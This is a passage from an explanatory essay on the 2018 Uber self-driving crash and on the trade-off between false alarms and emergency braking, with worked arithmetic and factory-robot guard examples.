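| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Unknown object, not moving | Drove on |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Drove on |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
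| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Began action suppression |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded the alert and planned to slow down gently |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | – | The employee took the wheel |

The car had detected her in good time, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was about to turn right.

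Rough estimates suggest that the limit on how quickly braking could increase, which was meant to prevent jolts, mattered at least as much as the one second of action suppression. When suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. If the software had started to brake then but kept to the limit, the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted later, 20 m/s² per second, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

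Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software controlled the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo ran simulations that assumed ideal sensors, and its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

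This left the employee as the main safeguard. She had spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards her phone and looked up only a second before the impact. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two to one. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing one. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that Uber had removed layers of protection without replacing them.

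### Why most alarms are false

The engineers' worry about false alarms was well founded, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets a real emergency once every 100,000 km, and its software detects every one but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the car brakes hard 101 times, and 100 of these stops, or 99%, are needless.

| One false alarm every | False alarms per real hazard | Share of needless stops |
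|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 100 | 99% |
| 10,000 km | 10 | 91% |
| 100,000 km | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.1 | 9% |

Software that raises only one false alarm per 10,000 km still makes ten out of eleven emergency stops needlessly. Because it already detects every real hazard, only reducing false alarms would lower that share.

Whether needless stops justify weaker braking depends on how much harm they do, for instance when the driver behind cannot stop in time, and not just on how common they are. Suppose a car brakes for one real hazard and 100 false alarms every 100,000 km, and braking for a real hazard prevents an injury half the time. The braking then prevents 0.5 injuries over that distance. If one needless stop in 1,000 injures somebody, the false alarms cause 0.1 injuries, and the braking is clearly worth having. If one in 100 does, they cause one injury, and the car would be safer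 without the braking. The two effects balance at one in 200.

Needless stops can cause harm in traffic. In the year and a half before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless braking did not cause all 25, since drivers also run into cars that have stopped for good reason.

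### When a stricter rule protects fewer people

In a factory, false alarms do most of their harm by changing how workers respond to alarms. A worker who has reset a robot a hundred times for nothing will reasonably expect the next stop to be needless too. Suppose a strict guard prevents 99% of injuries while it is on, but workers disable it 30% of the time because it is a nuisance. Overall, it prevents about 69% of injuries. A more lenient guard that prevents 90% while on and is off only 5% of the time prevents about 86% overall. The strict guard is better only if it stays on more than about 86% of the time.

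This calculation assumes that accidents are equally likely whether the guard is on or off. But people tend to disable guards for troubleshooting and repairs, when their hands are close to moving parts, so a guard that is off 30% of the time may be off during far more than 30% of the danger. A stricter rule can therefore lower safety by causing needless stops that do harm and by leading people to switch it off.

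Many safety engineers would reply that this is an argument for better sensors and machines, not weaker rules. A worker who disables a guard to clear a jam needs a safe way to clear jams. The DGUV survey supports them. When asked what would prevent tampering, 72% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine part, 67% chose a clear commitment by management, and 49% wanted managers to punish tampering more severely.

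The 2025 standard takes some steps toward this. Hartmann and colleagues report that it includes guidance on designing manual loading stations so that people do not bypass their guards. It also permits an optional high-speed mode for checking a robot's program, in which a person must hold down a switch that stops the robot if they let go or clench their hand. Safety settings now need a checksum, a number that changes if somebody alters them, which makes undisclosed changes easier to discover.

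Uber's changes after the crash also support the reply. The company removed action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and worked with Volvo so that the factory system could stay on. It also changed its software to keep a record of where an object had been after reclassifying it. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, early enough that no emergency stop was needed. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, a much easier setting than a 45 mph road at night.

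The reply is right about the long run, and the factory studies support it, since both Parma's and Bajrami's teams saved time without relaxing the distance rule. But better sensors take years to develop, and until then somebody has to decide how readily the machine should stop. If they make it stop less readily, they can reduce the risk in other ways. The simplest is to drive more slowly, because a car that takes a second to check whether a danger is real travels 20 m in that time at 45 mph but only 11 m at 25 mph. Uber's engineers could have let the car spend a second checking at much lower risk if they had also lowered the speed, kept the second employee in the car and left Volvo's automatic braking switched on.
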